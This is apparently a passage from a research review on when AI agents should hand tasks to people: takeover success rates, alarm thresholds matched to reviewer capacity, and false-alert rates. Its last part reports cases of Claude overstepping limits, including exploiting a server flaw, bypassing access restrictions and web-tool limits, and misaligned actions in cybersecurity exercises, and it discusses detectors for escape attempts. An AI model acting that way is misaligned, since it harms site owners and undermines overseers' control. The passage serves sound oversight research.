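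The assumption also limits the combined system to 90%, the same rate as the reviewers. At a target of 85%, every agent had to send more than nine in ten cases to review. Review may also work less well than assumed. Chatrath and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

### How well do people take over?

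Some researchers have measured takeovers directly, but with models as the successors. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) compares models that inherit the same unfinished work at the same point. It checks whether they find the relevant evidence in the earlier work and meet the task's requirements. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studies coding tasks that a Qwen model leaves unfinished. It varies what the successor sees of the earlier attempt, then records whether the fix passes the tests and how many tokens and actions the successor needs. Researchers could use either design with developers as the successors to estimate q and the effort of taking over.

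The studies that involve people mostly address other questions. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) describes two systems, CowPilot and Orca, that let users take control of web tasks, and a project, CowCorpus, on why and when users step in. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who use agents at least weekly watched a recorded run and judged whether it had succeeded. Judging a run is closer to the clinician's job in READY than to finishing the task.

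In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Deja and Sta. Maria, 2026), 73 people managed website content by hand, mainly through an AI assistant, or with a free choice between the two. Completion times did not differ significantly. Differences between people explained about half of the variation in how much they delegated, more than the task did. If people vary as much in how well they take over a task, one average value of q will suit few of them.

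None of these studies reports how often people finish a task after an estimator has predicted that the agent will fail. A team that wants to use the handover rule therefore has to measure this itself. It could give people a random half of the tasks that raise an alarm, let the agent continue on the other half, and compare the success rates. If people succeeded on 70% of 50 handovers, the estimate of q would be uncertain by about plus or minus 13 percentage points.

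### Fitting the alarms to the people

Even if every handover is worthwhile, there may not be enough people to take them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs a day and the developers can take 30 of them. The threshold should then flag about 3% of runs.

*LEASH*, which hands over to a stronger model, sets its thresholds from a limit on the share of runs handed over. It records the worst score in each past run and places the threshold so that the chosen share of runs crosses it. With a 3% limit and 1,000 past runs, the threshold falls between the 30th and 31st worst of these scores. Some tasks can also be handed over before the first step. If 1% of tasks go to a person at the start and the overall limit is 3%, later checks should flag (0.03 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or about 2%, of the remaining runs.

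This calculation uses all past runs, while a limit on false alarms uses only the successful ones. The calculation controls how many alerts people receive but not how many are right. The number of alerts can also jump when the tasks change. An increase like StopLoss's between two coding benchmarks, from about 2% to 33% of runs, would turn 20 alerts a day into 330.

When failures are rare, most alerts are false even if the false-alarm rate is low. The table assumes 1,000 runs and an estimator that catches 30% of failures with a 5% false-alarm rate, which is close to FailFast's strictest setting.

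| Share of runs that would fail | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 99 | 34 | 25% |
| 10% | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| 5% | 15 | 48 | 76% |
| 1% | 3 | 50 | 94% |

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, people spend about 13 minutes for each real failure they find in the first row and nearly three hours in the last. Alerts therefore become less useful as the agent improves, unless the estimator improves too. For half of the alerts to be right at a 1% failure rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.3%. By the sample-size rule for calibration, certifying that rate would take about 1,000 successful runs with no false alarms.

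People who have just checked 16 false alerts may well give the next one less attention. If they dismissed half of all alerts unread, the estimator would in effect catch 15% of failures instead of 30%. The experiments on agent alarms described so far can't measure this effect because they replay recorded runs or send the alarm to software. READY's fixed 90% accounts for neither this effect nor the opposite error of trusting the agent's work too readily, which Chatrath and colleagues call a central failure of human review. A team could check for both by mixing runs with known outcomes into the review queue and recording how often reviewers judge them correctly.

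### What a high score can hide

A team that reviews only runs with a low predicted chance of success can miss runs in which the agent succeeds in a way that nobody authorised.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several unintended actions by Claude. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

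Suppose two agents need data that requires a token. One works around the restriction and answers the question. The other reports that it has no token and stops. An estimator trained on final answers would predict success for the first run and failure for the second. Its trigger would send the second run to a person, who could supply the token, and let the first continue. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the first agent is more likely to produce the right answer. Neither would raising the threshold, which would stop more runs like the second before it stopped any like the first.

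The same was true of some more serious incidents during cybersecurity exercises. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic called Claude's actions misaligned but found that the models had been trying to solve the exercises throughout. A low chance of success would therefore have been the wrong warning sign to look for.

In one version of their analysis, Chatrath and colleagues use a stricter definition of success, under which a clinical verdict must be correct and the agent must have made no disqualifying error in reaching it. An estimator trained on such labels could learn to flag some forbidden shortcuts, but only the kinds that the labels already record.

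A trigger based on predicted success therefore catches incompetence but not misconduct, which needs a separate detector. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, regardless of the agent's predicted chance of success. Such a detector needs its own labels and threshold, and a good ranking alone isn't enough, as Gao's monitor for malicious instructions showed.
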